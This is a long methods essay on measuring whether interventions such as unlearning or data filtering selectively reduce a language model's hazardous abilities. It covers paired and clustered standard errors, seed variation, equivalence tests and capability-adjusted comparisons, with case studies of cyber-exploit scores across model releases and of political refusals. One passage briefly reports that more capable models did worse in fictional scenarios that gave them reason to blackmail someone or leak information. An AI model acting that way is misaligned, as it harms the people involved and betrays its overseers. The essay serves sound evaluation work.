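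This calculation is paired because it compares the two versions of the model on each question. If the developer used only the four scores and treated them as independent, the standard error would be 4.7 and the interval would run from −23 to −5. An unusually easy set of questions raises both versions' scores, so much of this luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and pairing accounts for that. Without pairing, the developer would need about 850 questions in each set to reduce the standard error to 3.2. Pairing also strengthens the evidence that the control score fell, lowering the p-value for its 6-point fall from 0.07 to about 0.002.

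Pairing helps most when the two versions give similar answers. Kübler and colleagues studied models compressed to run more efficiently, where about 10% of answers typically switch between right and wrong. Ignoring the pairing for these models would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. The factor was 1.5 in the invented example because the intervention changed many more answers.

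Some answers switch without any intervention. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same settings, 1.3% of its scores changed, and different software or hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%. These switches mostly cancel in the average, but they add to the standard error.

Asking each question several times and averaging the answers reduces the noise from variation in a model's answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how large a difference between two models must be to reach significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem, the difference must be about 11 points for an unpaired comparison and 8 for a paired one. Pairing and averaging together typically reduce this to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging can't remove the uncertainty from the choice of problems, and an evaluator who counts ten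 answers to one problem as ten problems will get a standard error that is too small.

### Related questions

The formula above assumes that each question provides independent information. That assumption fails if, for example, an expert writes four questions about each of 100 scientific papers. A model that loses its knowledge of one paper's subject will probably miss all four. In the extreme case where the four results always change together, the 400 questions provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the standard error is twice what the formula gives.

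Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for this problem. The evaluator takes each question's change minus the average change, adds these deviations up within each cluster of related questions, and squares each cluster's total:

clustered standard error = √(sum of squared cluster totals) ÷ number of questions.

If the deviations in a cluster tend to have the same sign, their totals are large and so is the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one. In the invented example, if both sets had four questions per paper, a correlation of 0.3 between questions about the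 same paper would raise the standard error of D from 3.2 to 4.4.

Safety evaluations often contain such clusters. Ko and colleagues wrote up to five near controls from the same document, and the 800 responses per condition in *PRISM* come from only 40 scenarios. Translations of one question also belong in one cluster.

When every sensitive question has its own matched control, the pair is the natural unit of analysis. The evaluator subtracts the control's change from the sensitive question's change and calculates the standard error from these differences. If a shared topic makes both members of a pair easier or harder, this usually gives a smaller standard error than treating the two sets as independent.

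### Variation between training runs

Repeating the intervention with a different random seed changes details such as the order of the training examples, which produces a slightly different model. Testing one model on more questions doesn't measure this variation.

Safety scores can vary widely between fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on harmless instructions, repeated each run with five seeds, and tested 150 checkpoints on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, checkpoints from the same model, data and settings complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

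Fraser and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The fine-tuned Llama models complied more often on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a single seed might have shown the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models. When they tested a single checkpoint five times at 0.7, the results generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a modified model is as consistent as the model it came from.

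*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switch between refusing and answering the same prompt. The average rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single test put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category. Testing only at temperature 0 would give steadier results, but they would not describe a product that runs at temperature 1.

Accuracy can vary just as much. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training datasets before they repeated one run with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That range was wider than any difference between datasets or training methods they had been trying to explain. But the share of reasoning in Greek hardly changed, so one measure can be stable across runs while another is not.

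To include this variation in D, the evaluator needs to know how much the gap between the sensitive and control scores changes from run to run. The gap is more useful than either score alone because a run that turns out badly may lower both scores, and that part cancels. Suppose that the gap has a standard deviation of 3 points, both for models trained with the intervention and for models trained without it, and that the developer has one run of each. Then

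standard error of D = √(3.2² + 3² + 3²) = 5.3 points,

and the 95% interval widens to about −24 to −4. With ten times as many questions, the standard error would still be 4.4. Three runs of each kind on the original questions would bring it down to 4.1.

A developer who applies unlearning to one existing checkpoint has no variation in the original model, so only one of the two 3² terms applies and the standard error is 4.4. That is enough for a claim about what the method does to this checkpoint. A claim about the method in general also has to allow for different starting models. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, split the variance into two parts. If an evaluator trains I starting models and unlearns each one J times, the variance of the average result is

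(variance between starting models + variance between unlearning runs ÷ J) ÷ I.

Raising J reduces only the variance between unlearning runs. SSD, an unlearning method, gives exactly the same result every time it starts from the same model, so it can look perfectly consistent when repeated. But across 75 starting models in image-recognition tests, the models' accuracy after SSD on the material they were supposed to forget had a standard deviation of roughly 21 points. Some other methods hardly varied on this measure.

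Lanyon and colleagues found that the choice of starting model also matters for language models. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model in about ten minutes, so repeating the fine-tuning is practical. Repeating the pretraining of a large model usually isn't, so a developer who filters pretraining data may have to use smaller models to estimate the variation.

Even a rough estimate of the standard deviation requires several runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three scores, but the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 2.3 to 27.7. With so few runs, an interval of plus or minus two standard errors is too narrow, and a randomisation test may be safer.

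Researchers who can't do more runs can at least state which variation they measured. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on safety training, sampled five answers per prompt from fixed models and notes that this does not replace retraining. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) used one training seed and does not present the variation from resampling test questions as variation between runs.

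### When "no significant loss" is not enough

Developers often want to show that an intervention left general ability intact. Finding no significant drop in the control score is weak evidence for this, as the earlier example with only 100 control questions showed.

In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) added a component called CLReg to an existing unlearning method, SimNPO. CLReg pushes a model's internal representations of unwanted material away from those of other material. They compared SimNPO with and without CLReg on 13 measures of capability and alignment. Every difference with a known standard error was within 1.2 standard errors, so they concluded that capability was preserved. The table shows four of the measures, with intervals calculated from their reported results.

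| Test | SimNPO | SimNPO with CLReg | Change | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (programming) | 45.1% | 41.5% | −3.7 points | −14 to +7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 44.8% | 44.2% | −0.6 points | −7 to +6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64.4% | 65.4% | +1.0 points | −3 to +5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.0% | 59.3% | +0.3 points | −0.8 to +1.4 |

The MMLU result supports the paper's conclusion well because it rules out a loss of even 1 point, but the HumanEval result does not support it well. The model solved 68 of the 164 problems with CLReg and 74 without it, a difference of 0.67 standard errors. That is compatible with no loss, but also with a loss of about 14 points, which would be nearly a third of the model's score without CLReg.

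The reported standard error for HumanEval matches the formula for independent samples, so a paired analysis would probably narrow the interval. If the version with CLReg had failed 15 problems that the other version solved, and solved 9 that the other failed, the interval would run from about −9 to +2 percentage points, and the conclusion would still be too strong for programming. The comparison is also between two unlearned models, so it can show whether CLReg does extra damage but not how much ability the model lost to unlearning.

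An equivalence test addresses the developer's claim directly. The developer chooses a margin, the largest change that would still count as unimportant, and tests whether the data rule out anything larger. This usually takes two one-sided tests, one against a loss as large as the margin and one against an equally large gain, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the slightly stricter 95% interval. If only a loss matters, the developer needs to check just the lower end of the interval, which is called a non-inferiority test.

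In the invented example, the score on the far control, the set of unrelated questions, fell by 1 point. Suppose that 6% of 400 answers went from right to wrong and 5% went from wrong to right. The standard error is 1.7 points and the p-value is about 0.55, so the fall is far from significant. But the 90% interval runs from −3.7 to +1.7, so the test would fail if the developer had chosen a margin of 3 points. The correct conclusion would then be that the evaluation was too small to show that general ability was intact.

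The margin should depend on the size of the claimed effect. An undetected general loss of 3 points would account for about a fifth of a 14-point selective effect but three-quarters of a 4-point one.

Developers also have to choose the margin before seeing the data, since a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the narrowest margin that its data would satisfy, which is 3.7 points in the far-control example. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports similar figures but treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence. That seems right, because a limit of 40 points could also be correct and still show almost nothing.

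Few developers state a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none gave a numerical margin in advance. What a model can do may also change even when its score stays the same. Of 145 pairs of compressed and original models with identical accuracy, 128 differed in which questions they got right.

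The same caution applies when D is close to zero. On the 320 sensitive questions that both versions answered in the refusal example, D was −0.25. Its 95% interval runs from about −6 to +6, so those answers don't rule out a selective loss of several points.

### How many questions and runs to plan for

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. It extends easily to D by adding the variances of the two task sets:

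questions in each set = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sensitive variance + control variance) ÷ D².

Here D is a fraction, so 10 points is 0.10. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size D. The variances can come from an earlier intervention or a pilot test. With the variances from the invented example, 0.260 and 0.156, detecting a D of 10 points requires 7.84 × 0.416 ÷ 0.01, or about 330 questions in each set. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many questions.

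Training runs can vary so much that an evaluation is impossible however many questions it uses. The next table shows approximately how many questions are needed in each set, still assuming a standard deviation of 3 points between runs.

| D to detect | No variation between runs | One run per arm | Three runs per arm | Ten runs per arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 points | 170 | 600 | 220 | 180 |
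| 10 points | 330 | Impossible | 620 | 380 |
| 5 points | 1,310 | Impossible | Impossible | 3,010 |

An "arm" means either the models with the intervention or the models without it. With 400 questions and one run per arm, the developer in the example had only about a 75% chance of detecting a true effect of 14 points. The actual requirements are somewhat higher when the developer has to estimate the variation from a few runs.

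The two sets don't have to be the same size. Sensitive questions often need expert authors and secure handling, while harmless ones are usually cheaper to write. If the developer kept the 400 sensitive questions and used 1,600 controls, the question-level standard error of D would fall from 3.2 to 2.7. Adding more controls could never reduce it below 2.55, the standard error of the change on the sensitive questions alone.

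Showing that a control score did not fall requires a separate calculation. Singh estimates that confirming equivalence within 2 points on MMLU takes about 2,160 questions for a typical compressed model, or about 8,660 for a margin of 1 point. If the two models are truly equal, these sample sizes give an 80% chance of ruling out a loss as large as the margin, but only about a 60% chance of ruling out both a loss and a gain of that size. Raising the second figure to 80% would take about 3,000 questions for the 2-point margin. If the true score has fallen slightly, the number of questions needed rises quickly as the fall approaches the margin.

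### What a report should contain

Readers should be able to recalculate D and judge whether another reasonable choice would change the conclusion. The next table shows what the developer in the invented example would report for the version in which the model refuses 80 sensitive questions.

| Item | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| All four scores | Sensitive: 280 then 200 of 400. Control: 288 then 264 of 400 |
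| Answers that changed | Sensitive: 100 lost, 20 gained. Control: 44 lost, 20 gained |
| Refusals | 80 sensitive questions after the intervention, none otherwise |
| D in percentage points | −14 (95% interval −20 to −8 from questions alone, −24 to −4 with variation between runs) |
| D in log odds | −0.57 (95% interval −0.85 to −0.28 from questions alone) |
| D on questions both versions answered | −0.25 points (95% interval −6 to +6) |
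| D with each control set | Near: −8. Same field: −14. Far: −19 |
| Training runs | One with the intervention and one without |
| Choices made in advance | Questions, grader, treatment of refusals, main control set, main scale, equivalence margin |

The interval for log odds comes from a standard approximation. An evaluator can also get it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples of questions from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating D for each sample. If the questions are clustered, the evaluator should draw whole clusters instead of single questions.

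The report should include the range across control sets, from −8 to −19, because it is the best available sign of how much the result depends on the choice of control, and an average would hide it. The report should also give the source of the estimate of variation between runs, since one run per arm can't provide it.

Fixing the grader in advance matters because changing it can greatly alter the score. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's responses to GSM8K, the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Developers should report any later change to the grader, along with the result under the original grader.

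The four scores are not enough to calculate a paired standard error, so developers should also publish the result for each question and mark which questions belong to the same cluster. If the questions contain hazardous material, developers can list the results by question number and keep the text of the questions private.

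## Comparing different models and successive releases

Every value of D so far has come from comparing a model with a version of itself without the intervention. Outside evaluators rarely have such a version, and developers don't always make one, especially when the intervention is part of a long training run. They can instead compare the model with its predecessor or with other models, but these also differ in size, training data, refusal training and much else, any of which could explain a gap on the sensitive tasks.

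Researchers usually predict a model's score on sensitive tasks from its general capability, then study the actual score minus the predicted one.

### Predicting the sensitive score

Suppose an outside evaluator can test only the modified model from the invented example, which scores 50% on the sensitive questions and 66% on the controls. The evaluator runs both sets on 20 other models that had no such intervention and fits a straight line to their results:

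predicted sensitive score = 1.5 × control score − 38.

A model that scores 66% on the controls should therefore score about 61% on the sensitive questions. The modified model scored 50% on them, so its remainder is 50 − 61 = −11 points.

Unlike a simple D, this calculation accounts for the possibility that general capability affects scores on the sensitive questions more than scores on the controls. However, the slope describes how scores differ between stronger and weaker models, and damage from unlearning may not follow the same pattern.

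The prediction is also much less precise than a comparison with the original model. If the 20 models' scores typically fall 6 points from the line, a new model without any intervention will score within about 13 points of its prediction 95% of the time. The estimated effect of −11 would then have a 95% interval of −24 to +2. In the comparison with the original model, uncertainty from the choice of questions gave D an interval of only −20 to −8. Adding questions would help little, because most of the scatter probably comes from real differences between models. Controls that predict the sensitive score more closely would help more.

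Errors in the control scores make the fitted line too flat. The line then overestimates sensitive scores for models that are weaker than average, so a weak model can seem to have a selective reduction that it doesn't have.

If most of the comparison models were also trained on data with some hazardous text removed, the difference that remains after accounting for control-task performance shows only how far the tested model goes beyond normal practice.

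### How closely safety scores follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how far common safety benchmarks measure general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most between models:

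capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so the sum works as a measure of general capability. It captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores. An estimate of ability from item response theory could serve the same purpose.

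For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their safety scores. This correlation is 100% if ranking the models by capability gives the same order as ranking them by safety, and −100% if the order is exactly reversed. The table gives some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
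| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists human-written attempts to bypass refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

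The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability more closely than many ordinary capability tests did. A developer could raise its scores on both just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such a gain as progress on safety "safetywashing", and found that about half of the benchmarks they examined were susceptible to it.

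How a benchmark calculates its score can matter as much as its subject. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the same MMLU questions, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score rewards correct answers as well as good calibration.

Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, since stronger models get worse safety scores on it. But when testing an intervention, a strong negative correlation with capability is as much of a problem as a positive one, because anything that weakens the model will also make it look safer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the extreme example that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design a weapon, which GPT-2 cannot do.

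These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, and later models may not follow them. They also describe rankings across many models, so they don't show whether a particular model is safer than its capability predicts. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that developers claim a safety improvement only when it exceeds what capability alone would explain.

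### Later tests of the same idea

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied the approach to AI agents. They ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They controlled for capability using partial correlation. They ranked the models on a safety benchmark, a second outcome and capability, predicted each of the first two rankings from the third, and correlated the residuals.

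The clearest remaining relationship was between AgentHarm and a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's refusals. The partial correlation was +0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Models score better on both tests when they don't comply with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues take the result as evidence that the tests measure something similar, not as evidence of general safety.

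Their adjustment probably doesn't remove all the effects of incompetence from the safety scores. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge but not the tool use that an agent also needs, and AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. In the main comparison of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm safety score and the second-lowest GPQA score. Bonás and colleagues found that the same model completed only 22 of 110 harmless office requests, so failed attempts may explain much of its good safety score.

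Correlations across a few models can also be misleading. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between scores on AgentHarm and R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents. The correlation was −0.64, but with 18 models it was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

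The relationship between capability and safety was also unstable. Across 21 models, the more capable ones tended to do worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −0.44. When the researchers added newer models, bringing the total to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16. A line fitted to the first 21 models would have made poor predictions for the larger set.

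*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* avoids some of this by recording separately when one of the eight phone agents it tests does nothing relevant at a risky moment. AutoGLM 9B chose the unsafe action 9.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.4%. But Gemini chose the safe action 62.0% of the time and AutoGLM 19.0%, because in most cases AutoGLM did neither.

Across the eight agents, the share of moments with any relevant action had a correlation of 0.91 with success at ordinary phone tasks. The share of relevant actions that were safe had a correlation of only 0.24, but this rises to 0.71 without AutoGLM, the weakest agent, whose few relevant actions were mostly safe. Eight agents are too few to show whether choosing safely is largely separate from general ability, as the 0.24 correlation suggests.

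Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in training between companies. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark built around human rights, scored 15 models on capability and harm avoidance. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on harm avoidance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on harm avoidance. If this pattern held for other models, a large improvement in harm avoidance would be hard to explain by capability alone.

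### Matching models on capability

An evaluator can compare the modified model only with models that have about the same control score, instead of fitting a line through models of very different strengths. This relies less on assuming a linear relationship. However, the matches are rarely exact, and even a small difference in capability can bias the result.

A regression can correct for what is left:

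adjusted comparison score = matches' sensitive score + slope × (model's control score − matches' control score).

Suppose five matched models average 67% on the control questions and 63% on the sensitive ones. The modified model in the invented example scores 13 points lower on the sensitive questions and 1 point lower on the controls. With a slope of 1.5, correcting for the 1-point control gap lowers the matched models' sensitive average by 1.5 points to 61.5%, which changes the estimated effect from −13 to −11.5 points.

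Tieman and Markou (2026) used this correction in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. They selected groups of five models whose responses differed most in structure and measured how often all five gave the same wrong answer. Because accuracy could affect both the writing and the shared mistakes, they compared each selected group with random groups that had a similar average and spread of accuracy among their members. They then adjusted each random group's result to the selected group's capability level.

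The selected groups still gave the same wrong answer less often than the matched groups. When each group decided by majority vote, groups selected in a similar way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers. Tieman and Markou could find close matches more easily than most evaluators can, because 38 models can form 501,942 different groups of five. An evaluator who compares single models may have only a few reasonable candidates.

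Matching models on capability also leaves all their other differences in place. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar MMLU and GPQA scores could have quite different safety scores. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail and leaking scenarios and more than half in the jailbreak test. A large safety difference that remains after this adjustment may therefore reflect a developer's general approach to training rather than the particular intervention the evaluator wants to study.

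### Political refusals in American and Chinese models

Some studies examine differences between developers. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether Chinese models refuse political requests in particular or are just more cautious in general. They matched 58 harmful political requests, such as help with manipulating an election, with 58 harmful non-political requests of similar severity, which served as controls.

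They tested four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four Chinese ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). In this design, country takes the place of before and after:

D = (Chinese political − American political) − (Chinese non-political − American non-political),

where each term is a refusal rate. D was +18.4 points, so the Chinese models' extra refusals were more concentrated on political requests.

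To see how easily chance could produce this, Liu and colleagues considered all 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four. If country made no difference, any of these divisions would be as likely as the real one to give a large D. The p-value was 0.243, because 17 of the 70 divisions gave a D at least as large as the real one did. With only eight models, the real division would have to rank among the top three to reach the usual 5% threshold, no matter how many prompts were used.

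The result also depended heavily on which American models the researchers included. Without GPT-4o, D was +16.8. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the most permissive American models, it was −0.9. Even if the severity matching worked, it could not make four models representative of a country's whole industry.

The second experiment varied the request instead of the model. Liu and colleagues wrote lawful, non-violent political requests and made three versions of each, one about China, one about a foreign democracy and one about a fictional place. The versions differed only in the names of the cities and the government, so each model could act as its own control.

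| Refusal rate | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models' refusal rate was 62 points higher for requests about China than for the same requests about a foreign democracy. General caution can't explain this gap, because it would apply equally to both versions. A reaction to place names in general can't explain it either, because an equivalence test confirmed that the results for the foreign and fictional versions differed by less than 10 points.

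The evidence is much stronger than in the first experiment, but it bears on a narrower question, because it shows that these models treat China differently but not why. Regulation, training data and the developer's policies could all contribute. The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, so the contrast between the two groups is about 39 points. That figure again depends on only eight models.

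The gap also depends on the language and on what counts as a refusal. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap was about 42 points smaller. The Chinese models gave evasive answers to 23% of the political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, and counting these as refusals widened the gap again.

An evaluator without an unmodified version of a model can often use the same design to test refusals. The design works less well for testing knowledge. A question about a dangerous virus and one about a harmless virus have different answers, and a model might know less about the dangerous virus even if nobody had tried to remove that knowledge.

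### Claude Opus 4.7

Developers often report a new model's scores beside those of its predecessor. It is hard to judge from this comparison whether training selectively reduced one ability, because everything else about the model may have changed too. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities. It also described a notable improvement over Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks.

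*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, reports that Opus 4.6 scored 74% and Opus 4.7 scored 73% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Higher scores were possible, since Anthropic's stronger Mythos Preview model scored 83%. If better programming normally brings better hacking, a flat score alongside a large coding gain is what we would expect if hacking ability had been selectively reduced. The flat score of 96% on Cybench, another hacking test, is weaker evidence because it is so close to the maximum.

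To calculate D from this, an evaluator needs a control that resembles CyberGym, such as reproducing ordinary bugs in programs of similar size. Other published gains are poor substitutes. The Decoder reports that accuracy on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about documents, rose from 57.1% with Opus 4.6 to 80.6% with Opus 4.7. Using this test as the control would give D = −1 − 23.5 = −24.5 points. But part of the OfficeQA gain may come from Opus 4.7 reading the pages better because it can process much larger images, which would not help with hacking.

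Another hacking test gives the opposite result. Anthropic measures how often its models can turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks, with partial credit for partial success. The next table combines the figures thezvi gives for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 with those Anthropic published for the two later models.

| Model | Full exploits | Partial success | Change in log odds of partial success |
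| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 22.8% | |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.2% | 45.2% | +1.03 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 68.8% | +0.98 |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% | 87.2% | +1.13 |

The three steps are almost the same size in log odds, but an effective reduction in Opus 4.7 should have made its step smaller than the later ones. The full-exploit figures are too low to test this, because both earlier models almost always failed.

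The two tests may disagree because the attempted reduction affected only some hacking skills, because it had little effect, or because Anthropic changed the test conditions between releases. The missing control is a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the attempted reduction. Even comparing two smaller models, one trained with the attempted reduction and one without, would be more informative than comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6.

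Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most hacking tests without safeguards, but about equal to it with safeguards on. The safeguards therefore hid the newer model's gain.

### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. It compared the model with the older Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, its strongest hacking model at the time. The tests ran without the usual safeguards, so refusals are unlikely to explain the differences.

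| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial success | 172 of 250 | 218 of 250 | 225 of 250 |
| Firefox: full exploits | 22 of 250 | 131 of 250 | 221 of 250 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

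In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a new flaw in open-source software and then exploit it. Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but rarely completed an exploit. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 turned 60% of its partial successes into full exploits, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8.

If partial success serves as a control for full exploitation in Firefox, the comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 gives

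D = (52.4 − 88.4) − (87.2 − 90.0) = −33.2 points.

This supports the claim that Opus 5 is especially weak at exploitation for a model that finds flaws so well. It doesn't show that leaving out hacking training caused the weakness. Finding flaws is itself a hacking skill, so the missing training could have lowered the scores for both finding and exploiting them. Writing a full exploit also takes more steps than getting partway, so a small general weakness would lower the full-exploit score more.

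In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes the model's relative weakness at hacking partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many general tests, which counts somewhat against explaining the weakness by general capability alone. To test the effect of the training decision, Anthropic would need to train a copy of Opus 5 with hacking tasks added. A simpler control would be to run Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on long, difficult programming tasks unrelated to security, with the same tools and time limits. If Opus 5 fell just as far behind on those, there would be little reason to attribute its weakness at hacking to the training decision.

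The comparison with Opus 4.8 supports a firmer conclusion. Full Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131, even though Anthropic had not deliberately trained the newer model to hack. Anthropic thinks general improvements probably explain the model's hacking skill. If so, leaving hacking tasks out of training won't keep hacking ability low as general capability rises.

The UK AI Security Institute tested earlier snapshots of Opus 5 on simulated attacks against whole computer networks and found them about as capable as Mythos 5. The snapshots completed an attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts, similar to the two Mythos models. On a better-defended network, their best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one further than any previous model, but they completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. On a simulated industrial control system, they averaged more steps than Mythos 5 but didn't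 finish the attack.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the Firefox scores. The institute builds its networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker may get through without writing a difficult new exploit. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and 8 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

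The choice of sensitive task therefore matters as much as the choice of control. An evaluator who looked only at Firefox would conclude that Opus 5 is much less dangerous than Mythos 5. The institute's tests are probably more relevant to a small company with weak security, and they suggest the two models pose a similar threat.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's comparison has a better design than either of Anthropic's because it includes a version of the same model trained without the intervention. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to use general capability to predict how the model would have scored without it. Constantin reported that this version solved 90.5% of the hacking tasks and the released model solved 81.0%.

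Removing the hacking material lowered the score from 90.5% to 81.0%, doubling the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%. The previous release scored 33.3%, so the score still rose by 47.7 points between releases. It would have risen by 57.2 points without the removal, which therefore prevented about a sixth of the increase.

Setting aside chance variation between training runs, these figures support the claim that removing the data lowered the model's success at hacking. They don't show how much of the reduction was specific to hacking. Text about hacking also contains a lot of ordinary programming, so removing it may have made the model slightly worse at programming in general.

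These figures lack a control, which would be an ordinary programming score for both versions. A score for the released model alone would not be enough, since it can't show how the model would have scored with the removed text. If removing the data had lowered the programming score by 1 point, D would be −8.5. If the programming score had dropped by 8 points, D would be −1.5, and Moonshot would have given up much useful programming ability for almost no selective effect.

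The hacking test is also unpublished, so outsiders can't choose programming tasks that match its length, tools and difficulty. Moonshot could run that comparison itself and publish the results without releasing the hacking tasks. It should also report refusals separately for both versions.

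## How published safety evaluations used or misused controls

Research papers usually report results in more detail than release announcements do, so readers can often redo the calculations and check whether the control supports the claim. The weak points tend to be in secondary checks that researchers added to rule out a general loss of capability.

### A control too far from the target

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li and colleagues address a weakness of many unlearning methods. Training a model to make one answer less probable makes others more probable, and these are often rewordings of the same answer. One of their methods, BS-S, has the model write the answers it is most confident in, then trains it to make those less probable too. They tested it on Zephyr-7B, with WMDP as the sensitive test and all of MMLU as the control. The table shows some of their scores, with D added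 for each.

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | D, biology | D, cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 64 | 45 | 58 | | |
| Gradient difference | 27 | 28 | 43 | −22 | −2 |
| Negative preference optimization | 27 | 30 | 44 | −23 | −1 |
| RMU | 29 | 27 | 55 | −32 | −15 |
| BS-S | 26 | 27 | 54 | −34 | −14 |

Li and colleagues claim that BS-S has the best trade-off between forgetting and damage to general capabilities. The scores clearly support this claim when BS-S is compared with gradient difference and negative preference optimization, which did much more general damage for the same amount of forgetting. BS-S and RMU are nearly tied.

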